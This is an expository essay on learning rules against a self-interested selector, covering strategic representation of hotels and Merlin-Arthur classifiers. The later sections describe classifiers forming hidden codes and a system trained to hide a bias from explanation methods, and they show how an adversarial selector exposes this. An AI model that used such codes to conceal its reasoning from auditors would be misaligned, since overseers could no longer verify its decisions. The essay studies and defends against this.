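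Only two of the 64 order-2 rules fit her four stays perfectly. One is the rule the algorithm returns, and the other lists only "balcony, sea view". They differ on hotels that have a sea view and a restaurant but no balcony. If she dislikes those hotels, the site will show her the view and the restaurant, and she will book each one she comes across. After one such stay, she can add the hotel to her sample and rerun the algorithm, which will delete the pair "sea view, restaurant" from her rule.

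With k = 1, the algorithm fails on the same sample. It removes balcony, pool and restaurant from the list because one bad hotel has all three, and it removes sea view because the other bad hotel has one. The list is then empty, so the traveller rejects every hotel, including the two she liked. Her taste seems to depend on combinations of attributes, which a list of single attributes cannot express.

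### Why the result fits the sample

Nair and colleagues prove that the algorithm makes no mistakes on the sample if the user's taste is *realizable*, meaning that some order-k rule reproduces it without error. In other words, an item is good exactly when it contains at least one combination from a list of k-attribute combinations, though the user doesn't know the list. Because of Theorem 4.6, they can use full items in the proof and ignore what the site shows.

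Any item that contains a combination on this true list is good, so no bad item contains one, and step 3 never deletes a true combination. Every good item in the sample contains at least one true combination, which step 4 puts on the final list, so the learned rule accepts every good item. Step 3 has deleted every combination that the bad items contain, so the site has nothing to show that would persuade her to accept them, and she rejects them all.

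The learned list may still differ from the true one. It can contain combinations that survived by chance, such as "sea view, restaurant", and it omits any true combination that did not occur in the sample. The proof covers only the items the user has already seen. The rule's accuracy on new items depends on the size of the sample.

The same reasoning lets her test whether an order-k rule can fit her sample perfectly. One can if and only if every good item contains a combination of k attributes that no bad item contains. So if any good item has lost all its combinations after step 3, no order-k rule fits the sample perfectly.

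### A method from 1984

Once the site's response no longer appears in the calculation, the remaining problem is a classical one. Logicians would write the traveller's rule as "(balcony and sea view) or (sea view and restaurant)". This formula is in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), which joins facts into groups with "and", then joins the groups with "or". If no group has more than k facts, it is a k-DNF formula, and if it never uses "not", it is monotone. So an order-k rule is a monotone k-DNF formula in which every group has exactly k facts.

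Valiant had shown how to learn such formulas, although the main theorem covers the version with "and" and "or" swapped. In that version, the learner starts with every condition of the form "at least one of these k facts is true" and deletes each one that a good example fails to meet. Swapping "and" with "or" and good examples with bad ones gives a method for k-DNF formulas, in which the learner starts with every combination of up to k facts and deletes those that occur in a bad example. Valiant notes in a single sentence that bad examples alone are enough for this.

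Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains the same method in two stages. With single facts, the learner deletes every fact that is true of a bad example. To handle combinations, she treats each one as a new fact, so "balcony and sea view" becomes one fact about a hotel. These new facts are far from independent, since a hotel that has "balcony and sea view" and "sea view and pool" must also have "balcony and pool". The method's guarantee still holds, because it applies however the facts are distributed.

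The 2022 algorithm is this elimination method with one change. Valiant starts from all possible combinations, whereas Nair and colleagues start from those in the sample and keep only those that occur in a good item. In the example with four hotels, both versions give the same list, because every pair occurs in the sample. Suppose that some hotels have a gym, but none of the traveller's four did. Under the 1984 method, every pair that includes a gym stays on the list, because no bad hotel in the sample had one. She would then accept a hotel with a pool and a gym, although nothing in her experience suggests that she would like it, whereas under the 2022 method she would reject it.

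When the taste is realizable, the two methods make different mistakes. The 1984 method never deletes a true combination, so it never rejects a good hotel, but it accepts bad ones that have something unfamiliar to show. The 2022 method can also reject a good hotel whose merits are new to her. Both methods become accurate with enough examples, but with a small sample, the better one for her depends on how many of the unfamiliar hotels are good.

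The elimination itself therefore predates Nair and colleagues. Their contribution is to show that a user facing a self-interested selector can apply it by restricting herself to rules whose results the selection can't change.

### How long it takes

An item with n attributes has (n choose k) combinations of k attributes, and the algorithm looks up each combination once. For m items, it therefore takes about m × (n choose k) steps, or about mn steps when k = 1. Nair and colleagues give this last figure as (mn)² at one point, apparently by mistake.

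For a traveller with 40 past stays at hotels with 30 attributes each, the numbers are:

| k | Combinations per hotel | Steps for 40 hotels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 435 | 17,400 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 162,400 |
| 5 | 142,506 | about 5.7 million |
| 10 | about 30 million | about 1.2 billion |

A computer can handle all of these, though a person working from memory would struggle even with pairs. The running time depends on how many attributes each hotel has rather than on the total number of attributes, q, because the algorithm checks only combinations that occur in the sample.

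With a very large sample, almost every possible combination occurs, so the list can have up to q choose k entries. Nair and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on q choose k, because there are that many rules with a single combination on the list, and each is the best such rule for some taste. The argument fails because a user who knows that her taste comes down to a single combination can find it without checking each one. Given enough data, she only has to note which attributes all her good hotels share.

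The conclusion is better justified when the list can be any length, because the list may then contain a large share of all possible entries, and just writing it down takes a number of steps that grows with q choose k. Servedio reports a similar limit for the classical problem. Unless k is close to the number of attributes, a learner needs a number of examples that grows like the number of attributes raised to a power proportional to k, and the running time is at least that large.

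### When no list fits perfectly

All the proven guarantees of the algorithm's accuracy depend on realizability, which excludes many ordinary tastes, including that of the traveller who dislikes building noise. Suppose her sample includes a good hotel with a balcony and a sea view, and a bad one with both of those and building noise. Every combination of features in the good hotel also occurs in the bad one, so the algorithm deletes them all. Choosing a larger k doesn't help, because her taste isn't monotone.

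When realizability fails, the algorithm can do much worse than the best order-k rule. With k = 1 and the four remembered hotels, it returned an empty list and was wrong about both good hotels. A list containing only "balcony" would have been wrong only about the bad hotel with a balcony, a pool and a restaurant.

A starker case is the version of the pool and nightclub example where 20% of hotels have both. Trying all four rules there led the strategic user to accept "pool" and be right 80% of the time. The algorithm wouldn't find this rule, because it deletes "pool" from the list if even one bad hotel has a pool. It would then reject everything and do no better than the agnostic user.

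One unlucky stay can have the same effect even if the traveller's taste is monotone. Suppose she has stayed at 40 hotels that had just a balcony and a sea view, and enjoyed 39 of them. She disliked the other because the lift broke down. If her records don't mention the lift, the algorithm deletes "balcony, sea view" because of that stay, and she rejects all hotels of this kind from then on.

A more tolerant version of the algorithm, which deletes a combination only if most of the hotels that contain it were bad, can still miss a better rule. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the traveller wants three of five features and the site can show two. Each of the ten pairs occurs in a bad hotel, the one that has only those two features, so the original algorithm deletes every pair and rejects every hotel. The tolerant version keeps all ten, because seven of the eight kinds of hotel that contain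 any given pair are good. The grouping rule keeps only four pairs and makes fewer than half as many mistakes. The user has to choose the pairs together to find it, because all ten look equally good when judged one at a time.

Nair and colleagues offer no efficient method for such cases. They point out that even finding the ordinary linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard when none fits the data perfectly. The traveller can still try all 1,024 possible lists of pairs when there are five attributes, but there are far too many to try when there are 20.

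## 2022: how learning effort trades against exposure to manipulation

The elimination algorithm leaves the user one decision: how large the combinations on her list should be. Nair and colleagues use this number, k, as the measure of her learning effort. Larger combinations can express more of what she likes, but they take more computation and more past experience to learn. If ĥ is the rule she learns and h* is the best order-k rule, her error splits into two parts:

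error(ĥ) = error(h*) + [error(ĥ) − error(h*)].

These are the approximation error and, in brackets, the estimation error. Raising k usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the traveller wants at least three of five features, and the approximation error falls as the order rises. The best order-1 rules, such as accepting every hotel with a pool, misclassify 10 of the 32 kinds of hotel. The best order-2 rule is the grouping rule, which misclassifies four. If the site has room for three features, she can list all ten combinations of three and make no mistakes.

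### How complex a taste is

Whether k is large enough depends on the taste. Nair and colleagues therefore define the *induced complexity* of a taste as the smallest number ℓ for which some list of ℓ-attribute combinations reproduces the taste exactly, so that an item is good if and only if it contains a combination on the list. Wanting a pool has complexity 1, wanting a balcony with a sea view has complexity 2, and wanting any three of five features has complexity 3. A taste that isn't monotone, such as one that includes a dislike of building noise, has no induced complexity, because no list reproduces it.

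The approximation error is zero if k is at least the complexity of her taste and at most k2, again provided that every item has at least k attributes, a condition the printed theorem leaves out. She gains nothing by raising k further.

If the complexity exceeds k2, the site cannot show everything she needs to see. Suppose a traveller needs a lift, a step-free entrance and a roll-in shower, and the site shows two attributes. She could accept hotels that show the lift and the shower. This works perfectly if every hotel with both also has a step-free entrance. If some don't, she has to misjudge either those hotels or the ones that have all three. Nair and colleagues prove that, in general, some error remains at any k when every item can occur. A rule without errors would reproduce her taste using combinations of at most k2 attributes, which contradicts the assumption that her taste is more complex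 than that.

Below that limit, a larger k can't increase the approximation error as long as every item has at least k attributes. (The corollary's wording is that the error "weakly increases", but in its formula and proof the error falls or stays the same.) *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (2024) gives examples in which a richer class of models leads to worse results when other parties respond to the learner, and concludes that choosing the class is itself a strategic move. The traveller avoids this problem because she commits first and anticipates the site's response to every rule she considers. When she considers more rules, her old best rule, or a copy of it, is still available.

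### How many past stays she needs

Nair and colleagues use the VC dimension to bound the estimation error. An order-k rule makes the same decisions as its list applied to full items, so ordinary learning theory covers it despite the selection. With q attributes, there are N = q choose k possible combinations. Each is either on the list or not, so there are 2^N rules. A class of 2^N rules cannot label more than N examples in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at most N.

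In its standard form, the bound says that if the user picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on m past items, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error(ĥ) − error(h*) ≤ C √((N + log(1/δ))/m),

where C is a constant. The printed theorem has an extra logarithm containing a quantity ε that it never defines. It also gives a realizable taste the same square-root rate, although the standard theory does better there. Under the square root, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many past items, while for a realizable taste it takes only about twice as many.

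A simpler argument for realizable tastes produces actual numbers. Suppose a rule is wrong about more than 5% of hotels. The chance that it is right about all m past stays is below 0.95^m, which is at most e^(−0.05m). There are at most 2^N such rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is below 2^N × e^(−0.05m). The traveller wants this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

m ≥ (N ln 2 + ln 20)/0.05.

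*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an argument of this kind only has to rule out a bad rule that happens to make no mistakes on the sample, without accurately estimating the error of every rule.

The table gives the results for 20 attributes and for 400, the number that Nair and colleagues use in an illustration.

| k | Combinations of 20 attributes | Past items needed | Combinations of 400 attributes | Past items needed |
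|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 340 | 400 | about 5,600 |
| 2 | 190 | about 2,700 | 79,800 | about 1.1 million |
| 3 | 1,140 | about 15,900 | 10,586,800 | about 147 million |

The traveller must know every attribute of each of these past items and whether it was worthwhile. If she stayed in a new hotel every week, 340 stays would take her six and a half years and 2,700 would take 52 years. With her forty stays, the same formula guarantees an error of at most 42% for k = 1 and gives no guarantee for k = 2. Computation is a smaller obstacle than gathering the data, since a computer can check pairs in forty hotels almost instantly.

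These are worst-case figures, and the worst case is rather artificial. It assumes that every hotel has exactly k recorded attributes, so each stay tells her about only one combination. The VC dimension is then N, and by a standard result no learning method can do well from N/2 examples. With 20 attributes and k = 2, N/2 is 95 stays. For any method, some taste and some mix of hotels give it at least a one in seven chance of an error of 12.5% or more after that many stays. She learns faster from real hotels, since a bad hotel with ten attributes removes 45 pairs from her list at once.

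She also needs far less data if she has reason to think that her list is short. There are about 1.1 million lists of at most three pairs from 20 attributes, compared with 2^190 lists of any length. The same calculation then gives about 340 stays, as few as for k = 1. With 400 attributes, it gives about 700 stays instead of 1.1 million. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this an Occam principle, under which a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. To benefit, she has to search for a short list that fits her sample, whereas the elimination algorithm keeps every good pair that no bad hotel contains. The search is feasible with 20 attributes, but with 400 there are about 85 trillion lists of three pairs.

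### When no rule fits exactly

The number of stays required rises steeply when even the best order-k rule makes mistakes. The traveller then has to tell a rule that is wrong about 20% of hotels from one that is wrong about 25%, and chance can hide the difference. To get within five percentage points of the best rule with 20 attributes, the corresponding textbook bound requires about 14,000 stays at k = 1, 108,000 at k = 2 and 635,000 at k = 3. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) established, up to constant factors, how the requirement depends on the best rule's error rate. Picking the rule that made the fewest mistakes on past stays comes within logarithmic factors of the optimum, but the traveller has no efficient way to find that rule.

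In the model, a given hotel is always good or always bad for her, even if no order-k rule captures the pattern. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that this assumption can reduce the number of examples needed. The saving depends on the class's diameter, roughly the largest number of items on which two of its rules disagree. When the diameter is finite, the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε, instead of 1/ε², as the permitted excess error ε shrinks.

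The traveller probably can't use their method, which applies the rule with the fewest mistakes except on items in the sample, where the learner repeats the recorded answer. She can remember that a particular hotel was good despite her general rule, but to accept it she must accept some representation of it. The site can then show the same attributes for every other hotel that has them, so she can't make an exception for a single hotel and loses the advantage of memorising.

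### Whether a small k is good enough

Since a larger k requires so much data, it matters how much she loses by keeping k small. Nair and colleagues argue that most of the benefit comes at very low k. In Lemma 5.7, they claim to construct a taste for which the approximation error falls quickly at first and then levels off, but the proof contains an error that reverses the result.

In the illustration, there are 400 possible attributes, each hotel has exactly 30 of them, and all such hotels are equally likely. Ten attributes are special. A hotel with none of these is bad, while three-quarters of the hotels with any given nonzero number of them are good. The proof takes the best order-k rule to be the one that accepts hotels with at least k special attributes. A quarter of the hotels it accepts are bad, and the printed formula counts only these as mistakes. But when k is 2 or more, the rule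 also wrongly rejects the good hotels that have at least one special attribute but fewer than k, which are three-quarters of all hotels in that range.

| k | Hotels the rule accepts | Error by the printed formula | Error including good hotels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 4.2% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 39.3% |

The error of these rules therefore rises with k. At k = 3 the rule is hardly better than rejecting every hotel, which would be wrong 40.9% of the time.

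This doesn't show that a larger k harms the traveller, because these rules are not the best ones when k is 2 or more. With k = 2, she can list every pair that includes a special attribute. Every hotel has 30 attributes, so this list accepts exactly the hotels that the order-1 rule accepts, and its error is again 13.6%. The best order-2 rule is at least that good, but how much better it is depends on which hotels are good, which the construction leaves open. The proof therefore doesn't establish how the approximation error changes with k.

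A smaller example still supports the bare claim that such a taste exists. In the five-feature case, with room to show three features, the errors at k = 1, 2 and 3 are 10/32, 4/32 and 0. The second increase in k helps less than the first, but the levelling off is much less sharp than in the original illustration. Nair and colleagues conjecture that the pattern applies more broadly, but it can't apply to every taste. Suppose there are only three attributes, all eight kinds of hotel are equally common, and the traveller wants all three attributes together. At k = 1 and k = 2 she can do no better than rejecting every hotel, which is wrong for one kind in eight, so the whole benefit comes at k = 3.

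### What selection does to a points system

Nair and colleagues also support small k with a result about users who score what they see. A score is *subadditive* if two groups of attributes never score more together than the sum of their separate scores. The simplest example is adding up points for each attribute. Under a subadditive score, a pool and a beach can be worth less together than the sum of their separate scores, but a balcony and a sea view can't be worth more. Nair and colleagues show in Lemma 5.8 that if a user accepts whenever such a score is positive, some order-k1 rule leads to exactly the same decisions, where k1 is the minimum number of attributes the site must show.

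The reason is easiest to see when k1 is 1. Suppose a traveller gives 3 points for a sea view, 1 for a pool, −2 for a small room and −5 for a nightclub next door. A hotel with a pool, a small room and a nightclub has a total of −6, but if the site shows only the pool, she scores it 1 and accepts. Any hotel with a positive total has at least one positive attribute, which the site can show alone. Her weighting therefore has the same effect as accepting any hotel with a sea view or a pool, which is an order-1 rule.

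Nair and colleagues take this as evidence that simple rules are highly expressive. It seems at least as natural to take it as evidence that selection removes everything from a points system except its list of attractions. The order-1 rule matches the score as the site exploits it, which isn't how the traveller meant the score to work.

The result also holds only for scores that she compares with zero. If she gives one point for each of five features and requires at least three points, the site has to show three features, and no order-1 rule has the same effect. A threshold above zero protects her in a way that subtracting points for drawbacks doesn't, because the site can hide drawbacks but still has to show enough features to reach the threshold.

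### Why the minimum matters to some users and not to others

A higher k1 would help the traveller who uses the points system. If the site had to show two attributes, a hotel with just a pool and a small room would score −1, and she would reject it.

Raising k1 can help a naive user, who takes what she sees at face value, even more. Suppose every hotel has three attributes, and one hotel has a pool, Wi-Fi and a nightclub next door. If the site must show all three, she judges every hotel correctly. If it may show only two, it shows the pool and the Wi-Fi, and she books. Lowering k1 gives the site more representations to choose from, and it needs only one that looks good, so against a naive user a lower k1 can never hurt the system.

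The minimum number of attributes the site must show, k1, makes no difference to a user who learns order-k rules, provided that every item has at least k1 attributes. If k is below k1, the site can meet the minimum by adding other attributes to a listed combination. If k is above k1, she in effect sets her own minimum by committing to reject any representation with fewer than k attributes, so the site has to show more than k1. In the example with three attributes, she can list the good sets of three and ignore every representation with only two.

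She has no such power over the maximum. If the site has room for only two attributes and she refuses to book until she sees three, she will never book.

### Whether the system gains from showing less

If the user's rule stays fixed, a higher k2 gives the system more representations to choose from and can never lose it an acceptance. Once the user adapts, however, Nair and colleagues conclude that "for the system, lower k2 is better", in a worst-case sense. She has no use for a k above k2, so a system that lowers k2 forces her to use a cruder rule, which may accept more.

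A small example shows how this can happen and how it can fail. Suppose every hotel has a balcony, a sea view, or both, and a traveller knows how common each of these three kinds is. She likes hotels with both and dislikes the rest.

| Balcony only | Sea view only | Both | k2 | Her best rule | Hotels accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 1 | accept "balcony" | 80% | 80% |
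| 20% | 20% | 60% | 2 | accept only both together | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 1 | reject everything | 0% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 | accept only both together | 20% | 100% |

When most hotels are good, the site gains from showing only one attribute. The traveller accepts some bad hotels because she would otherwise miss too many good ones. (Accepting "sea view" would serve her equally well.) When most hotels are bad, she rejects everything to avoid them, and the site loses bookings it could have won by showing both attributes. If the bad hotels divide evenly between the two kinds, the switch comes when a third of all hotels are good. The claim that a lower k2 is better for the system therefore holds only for some mixes of hotels.

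Even when restricted to the worst case, the claim does not hold in general. If the user can have any taste, the system's worst case is a user who likes nothing, and she accepts no items whatever the value of k2.

Nair and colleagues base the claim on Lemma 5.10, which states that for some taste and some mix of items, the system does worse each time the user raises k. The lemma is true, because it requires only one example and the 20-20-60 mix is one, but its proof fails along with that of Lemma 5.7. The proof reuses the construction with ten special attributes and the same supposedly best rules, which accept 54.6%, 16.8% and 3.2% of hotels as k goes from 1 to 3. Those rates would mean heavy losses for the system. But a user at k = 2 has no reason to adopt the rule that accepts 16.8%, since she would make fewer mistakes by keeping her order-1 decisions.

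Nair and colleagues also suggest that the two sides' interests partly coincide, because simple rules are in some sense better for both. Simple rules do reduce the user's computing time and estimation error. But she can already choose a small k, and a low limit k2 only removes her other options. With enough data, she never does better under a lower k2. In the first half of the table, raising k2 helps her and hurts the site, and in the second half it helps both.

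For someone with little experience, k2 may hardly matter. A traveller with forty stays can barely learn an order-1 rule, so she would probably use k = 1 even if the site offered to show ten attributes. The limit mainly constrains users with enough data to learn larger combinations.

### Unusual tastes and users who leave

Setting a single k2 for everyone affects users unequally. Nair and colleagues point out that a system that controls k2 in effect controls how complex its users' rules can be. Users whose tastes have complexity of at most k2 can in principle choose without error. Those with more complex tastes, described in the paper as fringe users with eclectic tastes, remain open to manipulation. Nair and colleagues see this as a question of fairness for later work.

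Complexity differs from rarity, though. Someone who will stay only in hotels with a chapel has a rare taste of complexity 1, and a site that shows one attribute can serve her perfectly. Plenty of people might want any three of five ordinary comforts, which is a taste of complexity 3. The traveller who needs a lift, a step-free entrance and a roll-in shower is exposed because she needs all three at once, however many others need the same. Even if the site showed three attributes, she would still face the second disadvantage of a complex taste: rules of order 3 can take far more experience to learn. She could avoid needing most of that extra experience only because she already knows which three attributes she needs.

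The model also counts every acceptance equally, so the system gains nothing extra when a user is satisfied. Nair and colleagues warn against concluding that systems should always keep k2 low, because people use a system only while they think it is worth using, and disappointed users may leave, possibly for a competitor. The model doesn't include this, but the 20-20-60 example suggests how much it matters. By showing one attribute, the site gets bookings for 80% of the hotels the traveller considers instead of 60%, but one in four of those bookings is bad. If she leaves after her first bad stay, the site can expect about four bookings from her in total. If it showed both attributes, she would never have a bad stay and so would not leave for that reason.

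## 2022 to 2024: classifiers trained against a helpful and a deceptive selector

The traveller in strategic representation knows what the booking site wants, so she can work out how it will respond to any rule. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2022) studies a classifier program that has no information about the selector's goal. The classifier, Arthur, sees only a small true part of an input, such as a few pixels of a photograph, picked by one of two selector programs. Merlin looks for a part that leads Arthur to the right class, and Morgana looks for one that leads it to a wrong class. Arthur isn't given the selector's identity, but it can answer "don't know". The names come from a type of proof in complexity theory.

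A hotel booking company plays both roles. It wants the traveller to reach the right verdict about a good hotel, as Merlin would, and the wrong verdict about a bad one, as Morgana would.

Wäldchen and colleagues wanted to make classifiers whose reasons people can inspect, not to protect a buyer. If Arthur decides from a few pixels alone, those pixels ought to be the reason for his decision.

### A code made of sea and sky

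Suppose every photograph in a collection shows sea and sky. Half of them also show a boat, and the other half an island. Merlin sees the whole photograph and knows its class. He could show Arthur the sea whenever there is a boat and the sky whenever there is an island. Arthur would soon learn to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and he would always be right. But sea and sky appear in every photograph, so neither indicates the class by itself, and Arthur learns it only from Merlin's choice of which to show.

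Such a code wouldn't harm a traveller using a benevolent booking site, since she only wants the right answer. But it defeats the purpose of checking why Arthur decided as he did, and high accuracy doesn't rule out such a code.

Morgana breaks the code in four steps:

1. She shows Arthur the sky from a boat photograph, and he answers "island".
2. Training penalises this mistake, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
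3. Merlin's code now fails too, because Arthur can't tell who is showing him the sea.
4. Merlin switches to showing the boat or the island itself. Morgana can't copy this, because an island photograph contains no boat to show.

The last step works because the selectors can withhold facts but not falsify them. Such codes also arise in practice. When Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur and Merlin without Morgana on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Arthur's error stayed low even when the pixels he saw carried little information about the digit. When Morgana was included and Arthur resisted her more than 95% of the time, the code disappeared, and his error rose when the parts he saw were small.

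### Completeness, soundness and precision

*Completeness* is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from the part Merlin shows him. *Soundness* is the share for which Arthur either answers correctly or says "don't know", whichever part Morgana shows him. For each measure, Wäldchen and colleagues use the lower of the two classes' figures, and write its shortfall from 100% as ε_c for completeness and ε_s for soundness.

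Completeness and soundness also apply to a traveller who accepts or rejects hotels. Completeness is the share of good hotels the traveller accepts, and soundness is the share of bad hotels the traveller rejects. The grouping rule for five features accepts all 16 good kinds of hotel and rejects 12 of the 16 bad kinds, so it has 100% completeness and 75% soundness.

*Precision* measures how informative a part is, regardless of who selected it. If Merlin picks part z from input y, its precision is the probability that an input x belongs to the same class as y, given that x contains z:

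P[c(x) = c(y) | z ⊆ x].

With equally common classes, the sea has a precision of 0.5, no better than chance, and the boat has a precision of 1. Precision is hard to measure directly for photographs and other rich data, because a part large enough to be informative may never occur twice in the collection. But anyone with test data and a Morgana can measure completeness and soundness, so Wäldchen and colleagues set out to prove that high values of both imply high precision.

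### The guarantee with a perfect Morgana

Their first theorem fixes Merlin's way of selecting parts. Arthur then chooses the best rule he can, and Morgana responds to it perfectly, so Arthur commits first, like the traveller. Let ε_M be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails, either because he doesn't get the right class from Merlin's part or because Morgana gets a wrong one out of him:

ε_M = min over Arthur's rules, max over Morgana's, of P[A(M(x)) ≠ c(x) or A(M̂(x)) = −c(x)].

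Here M(x) is Merlin's part, M̂(x) is Morgana's, A is Arthur's answer, and the two classes are 1 and −1. The theorem is that removing a share ε_M of the inputs leaves a set in which every part Merlin selects has a precision of 1.

The proof starts by removing the inputs on which Arthur fails. If Merlin's part from a remaining boat photograph also occurred in a remaining island photograph, Morgana could show Arthur that part of the island photograph and he would wrongly answer "boat". The island photograph would then have been removed already, so the two remaining photographs can't share that part.

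It would be natural to conclude that average precision on the whole collection is at least 1 − ε_M. Wäldchen and colleagues show with an example that it can be much lower. Take 14 pictures in two classes:

- The first class has six pictures with one fish each, all different, and one picture with six different fruits.
- The second class has six pictures with one of those fruits each, and one picture with all six fish.

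Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, wherever he can, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works for the 12 pictures with a single item and fails only for the two crowded pictures, so ε_M is 2/14, or 1/7. Yet each fish occurs in exactly one picture of each class, so a particular fish is no evidence for either class, and every part Merlin shows has a precision of 0.5.

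The code still works because the six fish could mislead Arthur about only one picture in the second class, so he makes only one mistake. Wäldchen and colleagues call this pattern *asymmetric feature correlation* and measure it with a number, κ. In the second class, any picture with a fish contains all six, so a given fish appears with probability 1. In the first class, a picture with a fish contains a given one with probability 1/6. The ratio is 6, and no other set of parts gives a larger one, so κ is 6.

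In the hotel example, each acceptable pair of features is more reliable than the list of pairs as a whole, whereas each fish is far less reliable than the set of all six. Of the eight kinds of hotel with both a pool and a gym, seven are good, so that pair has a precision of 7/8. Only 80% of the hotels the grouping rule accepts are good, because each acceptable pair admits a different bad hotel.

### The guarantee with imperfect players

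A perfect Morgana has to search every part she could show. That is feasible for small records. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven facts from a census record of 14. It isn't feasible for photographs, so their second theorem allows all three players to be imperfect. It requires only that Morgana is not much worse than Merlin at finding the parts he uses. Her *relative success rate*, α, compares how often each of them succeeds on inputs that contain such a part. If B is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one, then

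average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

The table shows the precision this guarantees when the classes are equally common.

| Completeness and soundness | κ/α = 1 | κ/α = 6 | κ/α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% each | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 95% each | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 99% each | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

A guaranteed precision of 0.5 or less is worthless, since an uninformative part already has a precision of 0.5. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, who adapted the method to language models, calculate in *Bounding Hallucinations* (2025) that 90% completeness and 90% soundness guarantee 0.28 bits of information about the class, of a possible one bit. This is the top left entry of the table expressed in bits. If κ/α were 6, the same completeness and soundness would guarantee no information.

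Nobody can measure κ or α directly from ordinary data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of parts an input contains, but if any set of pixels counts as a part, that number grows exponentially with the size of the image. α can be tiny. In one of their constructions, Merlin shows all the non-zero pixels of a nearly empty image. To copy him in a crowded image, Morgana would have to find the few pixels whose values add up to a given total, which is an NP-hard problem. So Arthur makes no mistakes in practice, even though the parts Merlin shows for that class are uninformative. An auditor who wants to test a company's hiring software this way therefore needs a Morgana as powerful as the company's Merlin.

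### Two small experiments

Wäldchen and colleagues first tried to make the system hide a bias. They used American census records, trained Arthur to accept only men, and let the selectors show one fact about each person. They then penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex.

When Arthur's training ignored Morgana, Merlin switched to a code, showing education for men and working hours for women. Requiring at least 90% soundness stopped the code from working. Under a moderate penalty, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex, which exposed the bias. Under a heavy penalty, Merlin hid it, but completeness fell to 45%, so the discrimination largely ceased. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks to hide the same bias from six popular explanation methods. Those networks still identified a person's sex more than 98% of the time, while the explanations gave it little weight.

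The second experiment compared the guaranteed precision with the measured precision on two pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Small parts of these simple images recur often enough to estimate precision roughly by counting the images that contain them. One part that Merlin selected from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. The guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision. The two were close for larger parts but far apart for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits, and completeness is measured only on the worse class. Wäldchen and colleagues had to assume that κ and 1/α were modest. The results fit that assumption, but two pairs of digits are a narrow test, and a guarantee far below the measured value would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

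### How hard it is to deceive on purpose

A high κ is harmful only if Merlin and Arthur find a code that exploits it. Wäldchen (2023) proves in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that finding the most deceptive code for a required completeness and soundness is NP-hard.

The proof starts from the known hard problem of choosing k points in a network so that as many lines as possible join them. Each point becomes a bad hotel and each line becomes two good hotels. The fact shown for those two good hotels can be one that no bad hotel has or one that they share with the two bad hotels at the ends of their line. The shared fact has a precision of 0.5. A deceptive pair tries to use as many shared facts as possible while exposing Arthur to at most k bad hotels, which amounts to solving the original problem.

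If a further conjecture about dense networks holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximation within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the worst possible deception, where m is the number of possible parts. For a hundred million parts, that factor is about 10.

This result offers only limited reassurance because, as Wäldchen stresses, it concerns the hardest cases, and machine learning often succeeds on problems that are NP-hard in the worst case. The code in the fish-and-fruit collection, for example, is easy to spot.

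### What "don't know" adds and what it costs

If Arthur couldn't give a third answer, "don't know", in the boat and island example, he would have to classify the sea as either a boat or an island. Morgana could then show him the sea in every photograph of the other class, which would reduce his soundness for that class to zero. The third answer lets him reach 100% completeness and soundness.

The traveller has less need for a third answer, because the booking site never tries to talk her out of a hotel. When she rejects a hotel after seeing only its pool, she means that the pool hasn't persuaded her, not that the hotel is bad.

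Abstaining reduces the number of correct answers. Suppose 30 good hotels have only a pool, and 10 bad ones have a pool and a nightclub next door. If Arthur calls "pool" good, Morgana can mislead him about the 10. If he answers "don't know", he avoids those mistakes but gives no verdict on the 30, even when Merlin is helping. Abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict is more than three times as bad as a missing one. In training, a weight sets this balance, and an Arthur trained only against Morgana could score perfectly by never answering.

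In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with larger images. When the selectors showed pixels, Arthur resisted Morgana but often failed to answer correctly from the pixels Merlin showed. The researchers then let the selectors choose from recognisable concepts that another model had extracted from each image. The selectors showed 32 of about 10,000 concepts for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs, and 12 of 64 encoded properties for CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of computer-generated scenes.

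| Images | Pixels shown | Completeness, soundness with pixels | Completeness, soundness with concepts | Accuracy with all concepts and no selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 1,500 of 16,384 | 96.6%, 100.0% | 98.9%, 100.0% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 of 1,024 | 15.3%, 96.3% | 83.3%, 100.0% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 35.1%, 99.7% | 67.0%, 99.9% | 77.1% |

The gap between the last two columns suggests how much the protection reduces performance, although on the photographs part of the gap comes from the classifier seeing fewer concepts. The soundness figures apply only to the Morgana that Turan and colleagues trained, and a stronger one might fool the classifier more often. They didn't calculate guaranteed precision, because the exact set of concepts Merlin picks rarely recurs.

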